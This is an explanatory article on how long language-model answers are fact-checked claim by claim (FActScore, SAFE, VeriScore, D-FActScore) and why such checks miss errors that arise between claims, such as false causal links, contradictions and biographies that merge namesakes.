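# Factual errors that appear only across claims in long texts

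## How long texts are fact-checked one claim at a time

A long text can be false even though every statement in it would pass a fact-check. A biography may join the careers of two people who share a name. A history may put real events in the wrong order, or present one event as the cause of another when it was not. These cross-claim errors lie in how statements combine, so checking each statement alone can miss them. They have become a practical problem because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write far more long answers than people could check by hand. Researchers therefore score the accuracy of such answers automatically, usually by splitting a text into single statements and checking each one separately.

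### Why a long answer gets no single verdict

If a model gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, one lookup is enough to check the answer. A page of prose contains dozens of pieces of information, and usually some are right and some are wrong. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three AI systems write short biographies and paid freelancers to split them into individual pieces of information. The biographies averaged 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 pieces of information, depending on the system. Wikipedia supported only part of the information in about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences.

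Some earlier researchers had counted a text as supported only if everything in it was. Under that rule a biography that is two-thirds right and one that is one-tenth right both score zero. Others had added a label for partial support, but annotators may disagree about what deserves it. Min and colleagues chose a smaller unit instead. An atomic claim is a short statement that carries one piece of information, taken from a longer text so that someone can check it alone. (Their own term is "atomic fact", an awkward name for something that may be false.)

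### From text to score

The literature calls the procedure "decompose-then-verify"; claim-by-claim checking is a plainer name. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, describe it as the dominant framework for checking long model output. An invented text about an invented person shows how it runs:

> Tove Aagesen was a bridge engineer. She grew up in Odense, joined the state railways in 1943, designed the footbridge at Vejle and died in 1987. Her bridges are poems in steel.

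A language model first splits the text, usually a sentence at a time, into atomic claims. Each claim has to follow from the original sentence, and together the claims should cover everything checkable in it. Each claim also has to make sense alone, so the model replaces "she" with a name such as "Tove Aagesen". Researchers call this decontextualisation.

A good system then filters out sentences that no source could confirm or refute. It drops the last sentence, that bridges are poems in steel, as it would drop advice, fiction or a prediction.

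For each remaining claim, the system retrieves evidence from a knowledge source, the body of documents it checks against, which is commonly Wikipedia or web search results. The verdict is always relative to that source. Min and colleagues ask whether a given source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in some global sense, because they note that sources can conflict and users have to decide which ones they trust.

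A model acting as judge reads the claim beside the retrieved passages and returns a verdict, in the simplest case "supported" or "not supported". Suppose the knowledge source has an article on Aagesen:

| Atomic claim | What the article gives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tove Aagesen was a bridge engineer. | The same profession | Supported |
| Tove Aagesen grew up in Odense. | A childhood in Odense | Supported |
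| Tove Aagesen joined the state railways in 1943. | The same employer and year | Supported |
| Tove Aagesen designed the footbridge at Vejle. | The footbridge, in a list of her works | Supported |
| Tove Aagesen died in 1987. | Death in 1978 | Not supported |

The last step adds up the verdicts. Factual precision is the share of a text's atomic claims that the evidence supports, here 4/5, or 0.8. In the notation of Min and colleagues, if $A_y$ is the set of atomic claims in a text $y$ and $C$ is the knowledge source, then

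$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all the prompts that it answers; refusals drop out.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. Equal weighting is the easiest assumption to question, since a wrong year of death lowers the score of Aagesen's biography as much as a wrong profession would.

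The score also depends on how the text is split and filtered. If the filter had let the poems through, the text would have scored 4/6, or 0.67. If the splitter had divided the railway claim into an employer and a year, the same text with the same single error would have scored 5/6, or 0.83. The number of claims varies much more between real splitters. Magomere and colleagues ran several on the same six test settings, and FActScore's prompt produced 22.9 claims on average, their own trained splitter 8.1, and a third method 1.7. A factual precision of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which system computed it.

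### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore began as a human evaluation. Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked each system for a biography of each person. Annotators then corrected a machine-generated list of the claims in each biography and checked every claim against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. At about $4 per biography, this was too expensive to repeat for every new model, so they automated it. One model splits the text into claims, a retriever finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and another model labels each claim true or false. For each system, the best variant of the automated method came within two percentage points of the human score.

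That figure describes averages, and it makes the judge look more accurate than it is. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a setup built on a weaker model, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support. The weaker model's setup made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Its total was closer to the human total for two of the three systems.

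Wei and colleagues published SAFE in 2024. It replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, which opened the method to topics far from biography, and added two steps after the split: one rewrites vague references and the other discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. SAFE also changed the score. Factual precision rewards brevity, since a model that writes one safe sentence and stops gets full marks. Wei and colleagues therefore combined precision $P$ with a measure of how much the text delivers. If $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ the number that a full answer should contain,

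$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

With $K$ set at 8, Aagesen's biography has a recall of 0.5, and its score falls from 0.8 to about 0.62.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue in *VeriScore* that the filter was the weak point. FActScore and SAFE extract every claim, on the implicit assumption that all of them can be checked, and SAFE's output included such claims as "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place". SAFE's relevance check also discarded verifiable claims. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor also sees up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Three raters compared the two systems' claim lists and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. VeriScore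 also showed roughly the contrast one would hope for between fiction and factual writing, finding 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in model-written short stories and 2.08 in biographies.

Song and colleagues also reported that when people checked 320 claims against up to ten search results each, the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%. The results for the rest were inconclusive, often because none confirmed the connection between the parts of a claim. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "not supported", so a low score may reflect a poor search as much as a poor text. Some assertions also lose their point when split into atomic claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence about what precedent the impeachment of Andrew Johnson set.

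### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Much of the work since then has tried to make checking more efficient and find better evidence. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) inspected the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one answer and judged 39 of them faulty, mostly because they were repetitions or too vague to check. Their system, FaStfact, extracts claims from long chunks of text instead of single sentences. The same model call also gives a first verdict on each claim, based on the model's existing knowledge. If the model is confident enough, that verdict stands. For the remaining claims, FaStfact searches the web and fetches whole pages, about 7,000 words on average, whereas earlier systems relied on search snippets of about 24 words.

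On a benchmark that Wan and colleagues had people annotate, the human score was 0.792. FaStfact gave 0.780, VeriScore 0.899 and SAFE 0.960, and FaStfact used about a quarter as many tokens as VeriScore. The comparison probably favours FaStfact somewhat, since Wan and colleagues say the annotators added to, deleted from and revised FaStfact's own claim lists. Wan and colleagues also noticed that a sentence-level splitter never produces a claim that a reader has to assemble from several sentences, such as the claim that a procedure described over two paragraphs has two steps.

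Other groups have rebuilt the older tools. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore 6.6 times, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore.

AI companies also use this method. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a check in which the model o3 lists the relevant claims in a response, and other instances of o3 take them in batches of ten, browse the web and mark each claim as true, false or unsure. These instances also see the full response, so they do not judge the claims in complete isolation, but the check still produces one verdict per claim and an error rate over claims. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the same release, shows a rate between 0.7% and 1.0% for the model gpt-5-thinking with browsing on. At 1% per claim, about a third of 40-claim biographies would contain at least one error if errors were independent.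 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether a response contains any error at all, based on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake.

Claim-by-claim checking has also spread to "deep research" reports, long documents that search-equipped AI agents compile from many sources. *DailyReport* (2026) scores these reports by the share of extracted claims that are correct, and *DR³-Eval* (2026) by the share of claims that their cited source supports. Single claims in such reports can be hard to judge. In an experiment in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), unassisted specialists with PhD-level training reached only 60.8% accuracy on a hidden set of claims with known answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which they audited labels instead of assigning them from scratch.

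Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *ElementCheck* that splitting sentences into claims removes context that the judge needs, so their system splits only some sentences. It maps which people, places and things a sentence connects. If the map is compact and in one piece, the system checks the sentence whole. If not, it checks the connections one by one, and where the evidence is inconclusive, it rebuilds a fuller claim and searches again. The largest unit it judges is still one sentence.

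Researchers still commonly use the older metrics. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of how to train models to stay within their knowledge, follows FActScore's procedure with an adapted splitter. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore to compare five training methods meant to make models more accurate, and found that none substantially improved on the untrained model.

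### What the method does well

Claim-by-claim checking shows where a text is wrong. An editor who is told that only the year of death is wrong in Aagesen's biography can fix it in a minute, but would have to start over if told only that the biography was false. Checking many texts this way also reveals patterns. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones, and that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. The method can also rank texts that are all partly right, as long answers usually are.

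VeriScore's verdicts on individual claims are fairly reliable, at least when it accepts a claim. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where both agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The overall scores are less reliable. When they re-checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision dropped by about twenty points for every method that produced long texts, a bigger change than any of the training methods had produced. True but irrelevant claims counted in full, and removing them lowered precision by another 4 to 15 points.

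Better evidence and better judges could fix much of this, because these faults occur in the handling of single claims. But the scoring formula counts each verdict separately and has no term for relations between claims, such as whether two claims concern the same person. A perfect score therefore shows that a text is accurate only if we assume that supported claims add up to an accurate whole. Chiang and Lee (2024) stated this assumption in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* and showed that it is false for some model-written biographies.

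## What a cross-claim error is and why separate checks miss it

Cross-claim errors take two forms, which escape separate checks for different reasons. Neither form has an established name; "false combination" and "conflict" will do.

In a false combination, the evidence supports each claim on its own, but the text as a whole is false. Suppose that Tove Aagesen, the invented engineer, joined the state railways in 1943 and designed the footbridge at Vejle in 1951. A biography could report both facts correctly but imply that the footbridge won her the railway job. This would put the events in the wrong order and assert a false link. A link is any relation that a text asserts between two claims, such as cause, condition, time order or contrast. The biography could instead credit her with a swimming medal that a different Tove Aagesen won. This would be a merged identity, which presents facts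 about two or more real people or things as facts about one. Another example is the model-written life of Dick Hanley, which Chiang and Lee traced to two men of that name.

When claims conflict, at least one must be false, but the evidence does not show which. A biography might state that Aagesen spent all of 1946 in Canada and, three pages later, that she inspected a viaduct in Odense that summer. If the knowledge source covers neither point, a checker has no evidence against either claim. If one document in the source supports the first claim and another supports the second, a checker that searches for evidence on each claim separately may accept both. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes this risk for incident reports that a system compiles from dozens of retrieved passages, where different documents can give different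 dates or causes.

Often the available evidence neither confirms nor refutes a claim. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, collected pairs of contradictory sentences from ChatGPT and could not verify or refute 35.2% of them using text found online. They obtained each pair by having the model write a second sentence for the same spot in a text, so the figure describes what ChatGPT was liable to say, not contradictions within one finished answer.

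Better evidence would help a checker find the false claim in a conflict. But even a checker that knew whether every claim was true would pass a false combination, because no single claim in it is false.

### Faults that look similar

A wrong year of death is a plain false claim: anyone with the right document can refute it without reading the rest of the text. Long texts collect such errors, and this accumulated risk is easy to confuse with a cross-claim error, since here too each claim looks safe while the whole is probably false. If a text makes 50 claims, each 98% likely to be true and independent of the others, the chance that all of them are true is

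$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

On average, one of the 50 claims in such a text is false, but it is false by itself, so a good enough checker will find it. Factual precision also handles this case correctly, at about 0.98. The 36% chance that all 50 claims are true assumes that errors are independent. With the same 98% per claim, that chance could be anywhere from 0, if every text had exactly one error, to 98%, if the claims in each text were either all true or all false.

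Omissions also differ from cross-claim errors. A biography that never mentions Aagesen's conviction for fraud may be badly incomplete, but everything it states can be true, including the links between its claims. Factual precision ignores omissions by design, and Chiang and Lee explicitly set them aside. SAFE added recall to account for omissions, but *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) measures only precision, because measuring recall would require someone to decide how many claims a full answer should contain. An omission comes close to a cross-claim error when it leads readers to a false conclusion, but the falsehood is then in what readers infer, not in what the text asserts.

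### The argument

The case against separate checks needs only two premises:

1. The method's verdict on a text depends only on its separate verdicts on the claims.
2. Two texts can yield the same claims although one text is accurate and the other is not.
3. So the method gives both texts the same verdict, and it misjudges one of them.

In symbols, let $D(y)$ be the claims $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that the splitter draws from a text $y$, let $v_C(a)$ be the verdict on a claim given the knowledge source $C$, and let $g$ be the rule that adds the verdicts up. For factual precision, $g$ is the average. Then

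$$F(y) = g\big(v_C(a_1), \dots, v_C(a_n)\big), \qquad D(y) = D(y') \;\Rightarrow\; F(y) = F(y')$$

Chiang and Lee illustrate the second premise with two facts: Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, and Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants. A text that states them in separate sentences is accurate. A text that says Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants *because* Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan is nonsense, but a splitter that keeps only the two facts returns the same list for both texts, so both score 2/2. They give this example among the limitations of their study, which dealt only with shared names, and say that earlier researchers had not evaluated this kind of falsehood either.

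The same problem occurs in texts more plausible than the Mount Fuji example. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events and had a language model write a fluent story in the new order. People who inspected 200 of these stories judged that at least 98% kept the events intact at every level of shuffling, and that at least 96% changed the meaning. FActScore did not reliably distinguish the true summaries from the reordered ones. Its AUC-ROC, roughly the chance that a true text outscores a false one, was 50.45%, where guessing gives 50%.

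The argument needs a small change for conflicts, because two texts with the same contradictory claims are both false. It instead relies on two texts with different claims producing the same list of verdicts. Suppose one text has two compatible claims, another has two incompatible ones, and the evidence neither supports nor contradicts any of the four. Separate checks return the same verdicts for both texts, although the second is certainly false and the first may be true. He and colleagues make the general point that when an inconsistent set of claims is divided into two parts, each part may be consistent by itself, so answers about the parts do not determine the answer about the whole. Splitting a text into atomic claims is the most extreme form of this division.

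In the Fuji sentence, the share of supported claims really is 100%, but that doesn't give users a reason to read the number as a grade for the text. They would need a guarantee that when every claim split from a text is true, the whole text is true too. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 121 works on formal methods in fact-checking and related fields and found no criterion that would provide this guarantee. They caution that its absence from their collection does not prove that none exists.

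### Could a better splitter extract the link?

The word "because" adds a causal claim that a checker can test. If the splitter listed it as a third claim, that Tokyo has its population because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, the two texts would yield different claims. The second premise would then be false for this pair, and the nonsensical sentence would score 2/3.

Magomere and colleagues trained a splitter of this kind. For each sentence, it finds the part that can be checked, rewrites it to make sense alone, lists the relations in it (causal, temporal, comparison, attribution and others), and then divides it into claims that preserve those relations. TriQua, another such splitter, stores a simple fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches "qualifiers" that can give a time, a place, a cause or a position in a sequence. The judge can then reject a qualifier and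 keep the fact it belongs to. Each qualifier counts as one unit in the score, so the text loses a point for a false cause but still gets credit for the true fact.

The objection therefore holds for a link that one sentence states openly, but it is a weaker defence of the systems that researchers have mostly used. *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, SAFE, VeriScore and Factcheck-GPT, on 1,080 texts that a model had written to contain many linked statements, most of them false, such as one deriving the rotation of Mars from its mass. The three systems detected between 1% and 3% of the linked statements and gave the texts average scores of 89 to 93 out of 100. They detected 22% to 52% in 50 samples from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A detector that Xie and colleagues built for the purpose found 80% of the linked statements in the model-written texts.

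Splitters still have trouble with connections that a text conveys without a connecting word. Most readers of "The footbridge at Vejle closed in March 1960. Aagesen left the railways in April" will suspect a connection, but there is no word for a splitter to extract it from. Xie and colleagues report that their detector missed a causal relation in a sentence that linked worsening coral bleaching to a decline in reef fish only by the word "meanwhile". Research on discourse, the study of how sentences connect, shows the same gap. The parser in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) classified relations between adjacent sentences with 89.61% accuracy where a connecting word marked them and 67.80% where none did. That parser is small by current standards, and a larger model may well do better, but Wang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Implicit Discourse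 Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs*, still call the unmarked case a challenging task. Even better models may not solve the problem entirely, because if careful readers disagree about whether the footbridge and Aagesen sentences assert a connection, no splitter can be simply right about it.

Distance adds to the difficulty. Magomere and colleagues let their splitter see two sentences on either side of the one it is working on. TriQua can handle a document in larger chunks, but when it does so it sees only the current chunk and the one before. A claim in the second paragraph and a claim in the ninth may never be in view together. Opening the view to the whole text raises the number of possible relations quickly, since 50 claims make

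$$\binom{50}{2} = \frac{50 \cdot 49}{2} = 1{,}225$$

pairs, and twice as many possible links where direction matters, as it does with causes.

Some errors can be found without checking all 1,225 pairs, and most pairs have no link worth checking. A system can test for merged identity by assigning each of the 50 claims to a person, which takes 50 decisions. It can test a single chronological story by comparing each event with the next, which takes 49 comparisons. I know of no general shortcut for conflicts. Claims can agree in every pair and still be impossible together, as He and colleagues prove, and 50 claims make 19,600 groups of three. A text also contains no sentence stating that its claims are compatible, so a better splitter would have nothing to extract.

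### What changes when the judge sees the text

The argument also assumes that the judge reads each claim without the surrounding text, but a checker doesn't have to work that way. In OpenAI's check of GPT-5, for example, the o3 instances that judge the claims receive the full response.

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) measured how much context affects a checker's verdicts. For biographies written by 12 language models, the judge received the source document, one atomic claim and a fuller sentence as context, and was told to verify only the claim. The average score was 33.0% for claims without a context sentence and 41.5% for the same claims with their original sentences. When the system rewrote each sentence to stand alone before splitting it into claims, context raised the score from 44.6% to 61.5%. The claims in each comparison were identical, so the verdicts depended on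 more than the claims, and the first premise does not hold for such a checker.

However, the scores went up, probably because context lets the judge check claims such as "He was a director", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. Wanner and colleagues did not test whether context also exposes false combinations. It would probably help little with false links, because the judge is still asked whether Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants, and the right answer is yes whatever sentence stands beside the claim. The false "because" belongs to neither claim, so neither verdict covers it. A judge that marked the Tokyo claim down for the false link would be giving a wrong verdict on the claim to get a fairer score for the text.

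Context can help more with merged identities than with conflicts between claims. Chiang and Lee point out that, without context, some judges return the same verdict on a claim regardless of which biography it came from. A judge given the context that Tove Aagesen was an engineer can at least check whether the medal winner was the same Aagesen. In a conflict, the judge may detect that the claims about Canada and Odense are inconsistent, but it still has to choose which one to reject.

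Once the judge sees the text, the argument no longer proves that the method must fail, and only experiments can show how well a particular judge uses the text. A designer can also stop splitting the text into claims and use a whole-text judge, a language model that reads the entire text and gives one verdict. The argument doesn't apply to a whole-text judge at all, but a single verdict doesn't show an editor which claim to correct.

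### Earlier findings in research on summaries

Researchers who study automatic summaries described these errors before FActScore existed. They count anything in a summary that the source article does not support as an error. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) sorted such errors by where they arise. Some, such as a wrong name or date, occur within a single statement. Others, which they call discourse errors, occur between statements and come in two types.

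A link error gets the relation between statements wrong. In an example from Pagnoni and colleagues, an article says that scientists sequenced the DNA of the Ebola virus, identified possible vaccines and then ran successful trials. The faulty summary puts the trials before the sequencing. A coreference error is a pronoun or similar expression that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. In their example, "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely" follows a sentence about the approval of the Ebola vaccine, and the summary never mentions the scientists who said it. Decontextualisation can turn some coreference errors into plain false claims, if the splitter replaces the pronoun with whatever a reader would take it to mean. It does not help in the same way with merged identities, where the name itself is ambiguous.

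Pagnoni and colleagues had three people label every sentence of 2,250 machine-written summaries, with the whole summary in view so they could spot errors between sentences. One of the two datasets contained only one-sentence summaries, so it had no discourse errors. In the other, where summaries averaged three sentences, coreference errors were among the two most frequent types. The better models of the time made fewer errors overall, mostly because they got single statements right more often, so discourse errors made up a larger share of the errors that remained.

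The automatic metrics of the time handled discourse errors poorly. Two that generated questions and compared answers correlated negatively with human judgement on these errors, and a third, FactCC, hardly correlated at all. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) similarly reports that its three models generally did worst on discourse errors in the same data. It is less clear how often these errors occur. *FRSUM* (2022), a study of newer summarisers, found so few coreference and link errors that it grouped them with grammatical errors under "other".

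Summaries made entirely of copied text show this kind of error most clearly. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examined 1,600 such summaries, which 16 systems made from 100 news articles by selecting sentences or parts of sentences. Each copied passage matches the article, so any error must come from how the passages are combined. One article explained that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, but that they do leave thousands of pounds of rubbish, and "that's why" an Indian army team planned a clean-up. A summary copied the sentences about the failed climbs and the army team but left out the part about rubbish between them, so it gave the failed climbs as the reason for the team's expedition.

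People found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. Besides false combinations, that figure includes pronouns with no clear reference (15.4%) and connecting words with nothing to connect to (10.7%). Another 4.9% misled in some other way, such as a summary that could leave readers thinking football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest. Only wrong references (3.9%) and wrong connections (1.1%) made a summary say something the article did not support, so at most one copied summary in twenty was false in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues did not count unmarked relations, because these were rare in the data and would have caused much disagreement among annotators.

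The number of problems depended on how a system chose its passages. Two systems that picked the passages that overlapped most with a human-written summary had the most problems. The system with the fewest copied the first three sentences of each article, so each sentence after the first still came right after the one it was written to follow.

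## Two people merged into one biography

Zhang, Wan and Bansal's copied summaries went wrong when a system put an accurate passage next to one it didn't belong with. Two people can be merged in a similar way, when a system puts passages about each of them together and a reader takes them for the same person. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, a column for search marketers, calls this error "entity conflation".

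Chiang and Lee define merging by comparing the number of real people whose facts appear in a text with the number of people of that name whom a reader with no outside knowledge would find there. A text has merged three namesakes if it covers all three but the reader sees only one. A text that introduces each of them is accurate, though it may be more than the reader wanted.

### Dick Hanley and John Hemming

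Wikipedia has an article on a swimmer named Dick Hanley, born in 1936, and another on an American football figure of the same name, who died on 16 December 1970. Chiang and Lee gave Llama-13b-chat, a small open model from 2023, Wikipedia passages and asked it for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model combined the swimmer's birth and the football figure's death in one biography, which would lead a reader to conclude that the swimmer had died at about 34.

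This biography has a FActScore of 100%, because one article supports the birth and the other supports the death.

The error in Chiang and Lee's other example is harder to spot. The biography opens with John Hemming, a historian and explorer born in 1935 who studied the Incas and the peoples of the Amazon. It describes his birth in Vancouver and childhood in England, then says he "went on to study" at Clapham Grammar School before taking a physics degree at Magdalen College, Oxford. Chiang and Lee trace the school to a second John Hemming and the degree to a third. The FActScore is again 100%, but their metric, which accounts for who each claim is about, gives 71%.

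A text can cover two people without merging them. Asked about Joseph F. Smith, one model described a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and then separately introduced a congressman from Pennsylvania. The prose is clumsy (the congressman "was also born in 1920"), but nobody would mistake the two for one man. The text scores 87% on both metrics, and its unsupported claims did not come from merging the two men.

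### Checking each person against one page

The metric that gave Hemming's biography 71% is called D-FActScore, short for Disambig-FActScore. It keeps FActScore's atomic claims and restricts the evidence that each claim may draw on. Once a model has split the text, the method runs as follows:

1. Sort the claims into groups. Two claims belong together if a reader without outside knowledge may think that they concern the same person.
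2. Link each group to one real person, the one in the knowledge source who fits its claims best.
3. Check every claim in the group against that person's page and no other.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims in the text.

Suppose the claims $A_y$ of a text $y$ fall into groups $A_{y,1}, \dots, A_{y,N}$, and let $C_e$ be the page of person $e$. The automated version links group $i$ to the person whose page supports the largest share of its claims:

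$$e_i^* = \arg\max_{e} \frac{1}{|A_{y,i}|} \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[\,C_e \text{ supports } a\,]$$

The score is then

$$\text{D-FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[\,C_{e_i^*} \text{ supports } a\,]$$

This is the FActScore formula with one person's page in place of the whole knowledge source. To see the difference, suppose that Tove Aagesen, the invented engineer, shares her name with a swimmer, that each has a page, and that a model writes: "Tove Aagesen was Danish. She grew up in Odense, joined the state railways in 1943, designed the footbridge at Vejle and won a swimming medal in 1948."

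| Atomic claim | Engineer's page | Swimmer's page |
|---|---|---|
| Tove Aagesen was Danish. | Supports | Supports |
| Tove Aagesen grew up in Odense. | Supports | Does not support |
| Tove Aagesen joined the state railways in 1943. | Supports | Does not support |
| Tove Aagesen designed the footbridge at Vejle. | Supports | Does not support |
| Tove Aagesen won a swimming medal in 1948. | Does not support | Supports |

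Each claim has a page that supports it, so factual precision is 5/5. A reader would take all five claims to be about one woman, so they form one group. The engineer's page supports four of them and the swimmer's page supports two, so the method links the group to the engineer, rejects the medal and returns 4/5. If the model had given the same facts but written "Another Tove Aagesen, a swimmer, won a medal in 1948", the medal would form its own group, the method would check it against the swimmer's page, and the text would score 5/5.

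With the same judge, D-FActScore can never exceed FActScore, because each person's page is part of the larger source. If a text merges $k$ people and every claim is true of at least one of them, D-FActScore is at least $1/k$, because the best-fitting page supports at least that share of the claims. A biography that takes half its claims from each of two people therefore scores at least 50%, even though it is about as wrong as a merged identity can be.

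Like FActScore, D-FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so including a namesake's criminal record lowers a text's score no more than including a namesake's grammar school. It also doesn't measure whether the text is about the person the user had in mind. An accurate biography of the swimmer gets a perfect score even if it is useless to a user who wanted the football man.

### Five hundred shared names

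To find names that could lead to merged biographies, Chiang and Lee randomly drew 500 from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles with the same name. They called the collection AmbigBio. On average, 4.6 people in Wikipedia share each name.

For each name, a search component retrieved five 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each model received the passages, two worked examples, and an instruction to write an accurate and concise biography using only the passages and citing them. On average, the passages covered about 2.2 people with the right name, and their titles kept Wikipedia's labels, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". The models therefore had much of the information they needed to tell the people apart.

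Chiang and Lee hired three freelancers with fact-checking experience to annotate 300 of the resulting paragraphs, 100 from each of three models, with about 21 claims per paragraph. The annotators decided how many people a reader would think the text described, matched each person to a Wikipedia page and checked the claims against that page. For comparison, they also marked whether any Wikipedia page supported each claim, as FActScore requires.

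| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Difference | People a reader sees | People the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns explain most of the pattern. Llama's paragraphs nearly always read as if they described one person, although their facts came from 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually wrote about more than one person and made that clear.

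Chiang and Lee take the difference between the two scores as a measure of how readily a model mixes people up, but it may also reflect which pages each score accepts as evidence. FActScore accepts support from any Wikipedia page, while D-FActScore accepts only the page of the person concerned. If only the article on the Vejle footbridge named its designer, a true claim that Aagesen designed it would lower the D-FActScore even though the model had not confused him with anyone. This could account for part of ChatGPT's 6.2-point difference, given how closely its two counts of people agree.

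The two metrics also rank the open models differently. Llama leads Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore but trails it by 4.8 on D-FActScore. When Chiang and Lee read the paragraphs, they found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the retrieved passages, which raises its FActScore because that metric checks sentences one at a time. Tulu copied less faithfully but kept namesakes apart more often, so choosing between the two by FActScore would favor the model that more often merged different people into one biography.

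Two annotators labeled the same text for only ten paragraphs per model. They agreed on the number of people in a paragraph nine times out of ten for each open model and every time for ChatGPT. They agreed less often on single claims, in 74% of cases for Llama and about 85% for the others. The exact size of Llama's drop is therefore less certain than the fact that it dropped furthest.

### Automating the check

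Checking a paragraph by hand took three to five minutes and cost $2, so Chiang and Lee automated this method too. GPT-3.5 splits the text and groups the claims, and ChatGPT checks each claim against the linked page. Trying every person in Wikipedia as a match would take too long, so the system considers only people in the five retrieved passages.

On the same 300 paragraphs, the automated version ranked the models in the same order as the annotators but found much less merging. Llama's drop was 8.9 points instead of 16.4, and ChatGPT's was 2.4 instead of 6.2. A lenient judge is a likelier cause than grouping, because the automated count of people a reader would see stayed within 0.1 of the human count for every model. ChatGPT's mistakes as a judge in FActScore were mostly lenient ones, and here each such mistake hides a borrowed fact.

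For individual texts, the correlation between automated and human scores was 0.75 overall but only 0.51 for ChatGPT's texts. Chiang and Lee attribute the lower correlation to the narrow range of ChatGPT's scores, most of which were between 90 and 100. The automated metric can compare models, but an editor should not rely on it to decide whether a particular biography has merged two people.

Chiang and Lee then ran it on all 500 names and added two more models:

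| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader sees | People the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.7 | 95.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-70b-chat | 94.8 | 86.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.6 | 86.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 94.2 | 88.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Vicuna-7b | 90.0 | 87.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The larger Llama has about five times as many parameters as the smaller one but scored less than half a point higher on D-FActScore. Its texts included more people, but it left as many of them unseparated as the smaller model did, about one person for every two texts.

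Tulu beat the smaller Llama on D-FActScore in every comparison Chiang and Lee ran. The reversal is less certain because it also requires Llama to lead on FActScore. Llama led by 0.4 points in the table above, but Tulu led on both metrics when Chiang and Lee gave the models different worked examples, and again when the automated system scored the 300 annotated paragraphs.

Those worked examples were meant to fix this problem. One version included ambiguous names to teach the models to handle them, and the other did not. The ambiguous examples brought no consistent improvement. The answer given in each example covered only one of the people who shared the name, so the examples may have taught the models to pick one person rather than to keep two apart.

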